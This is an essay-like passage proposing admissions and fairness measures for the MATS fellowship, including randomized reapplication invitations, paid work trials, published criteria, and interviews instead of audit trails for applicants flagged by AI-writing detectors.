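MATS could run a randomized test of invitations to reapply without changing whom it admits. In summer 2026, 678 people reached mentors but did not receive an offer. MATS could send a personal invitation to a random half of such a group and compare how many in each half apply again. If invitations raised the share from 30% to 40%, one round would have nearly an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A later comparison could show whether the extra applicants were strong.

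Short trials let people show abilities that an application hides, and Barnes's experience at the bootcamp is an encouraging example. But trials can also be misleading. As a manager, Barnes found that people's performance depended heavily on whether they worked from the office and how much attention they received. A programme could reduce this problem by giving everyone similar supervision. It should also pay participants in longer trials, or it will lose people who cannot afford to work for nothing.

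Published criteria might help people who underestimate themselves. Chan notes that candidates often don't know how high an employer sets its standards or how willing it is to take someone inexperienced. A programme could publish anonymised examples of successful applicants, including some with unusual backgrounds, without giving away the answers to its tests. MATS's analysis also recommends a clearer policy on AI use, which would let honest applicants know what is allowed before they write. There is no direct evidence yet that either measure works.

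Appeals are most useful when the programme may have a fact wrong, such as a lost file or a false accusation of cheating. NeurIPS (2026) found that a detector marked 273 of 969 position papers, or 28.2%, as substantially AI-written. NeurIPS asked authors whose papers showed significant AI involvement for an audit trail proving that they had followed its rules. Honest authors can clear themselves this way, but those who did not keep drafts may be unable to. A fellowship could instead ask a flagged applicant to discuss the answer for 15 minutes. Doing this for all 430 people would take about 108 hours, but MATS could save most of that time by calling only those the flag might otherwise exclude.

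When a programme objects to a project, it can often change the project and keep the person, as Stanford's ethics panel did. This works much better for honest mistakes than for ill will, because a dishonest researcher can agree to the changes and then ignore them. An adviser on hazardous findings could also save work that people avoid out of fear, by inviting worried researchers to describe a project before they abandon it and telling them plainly when it is safe to go ahead.
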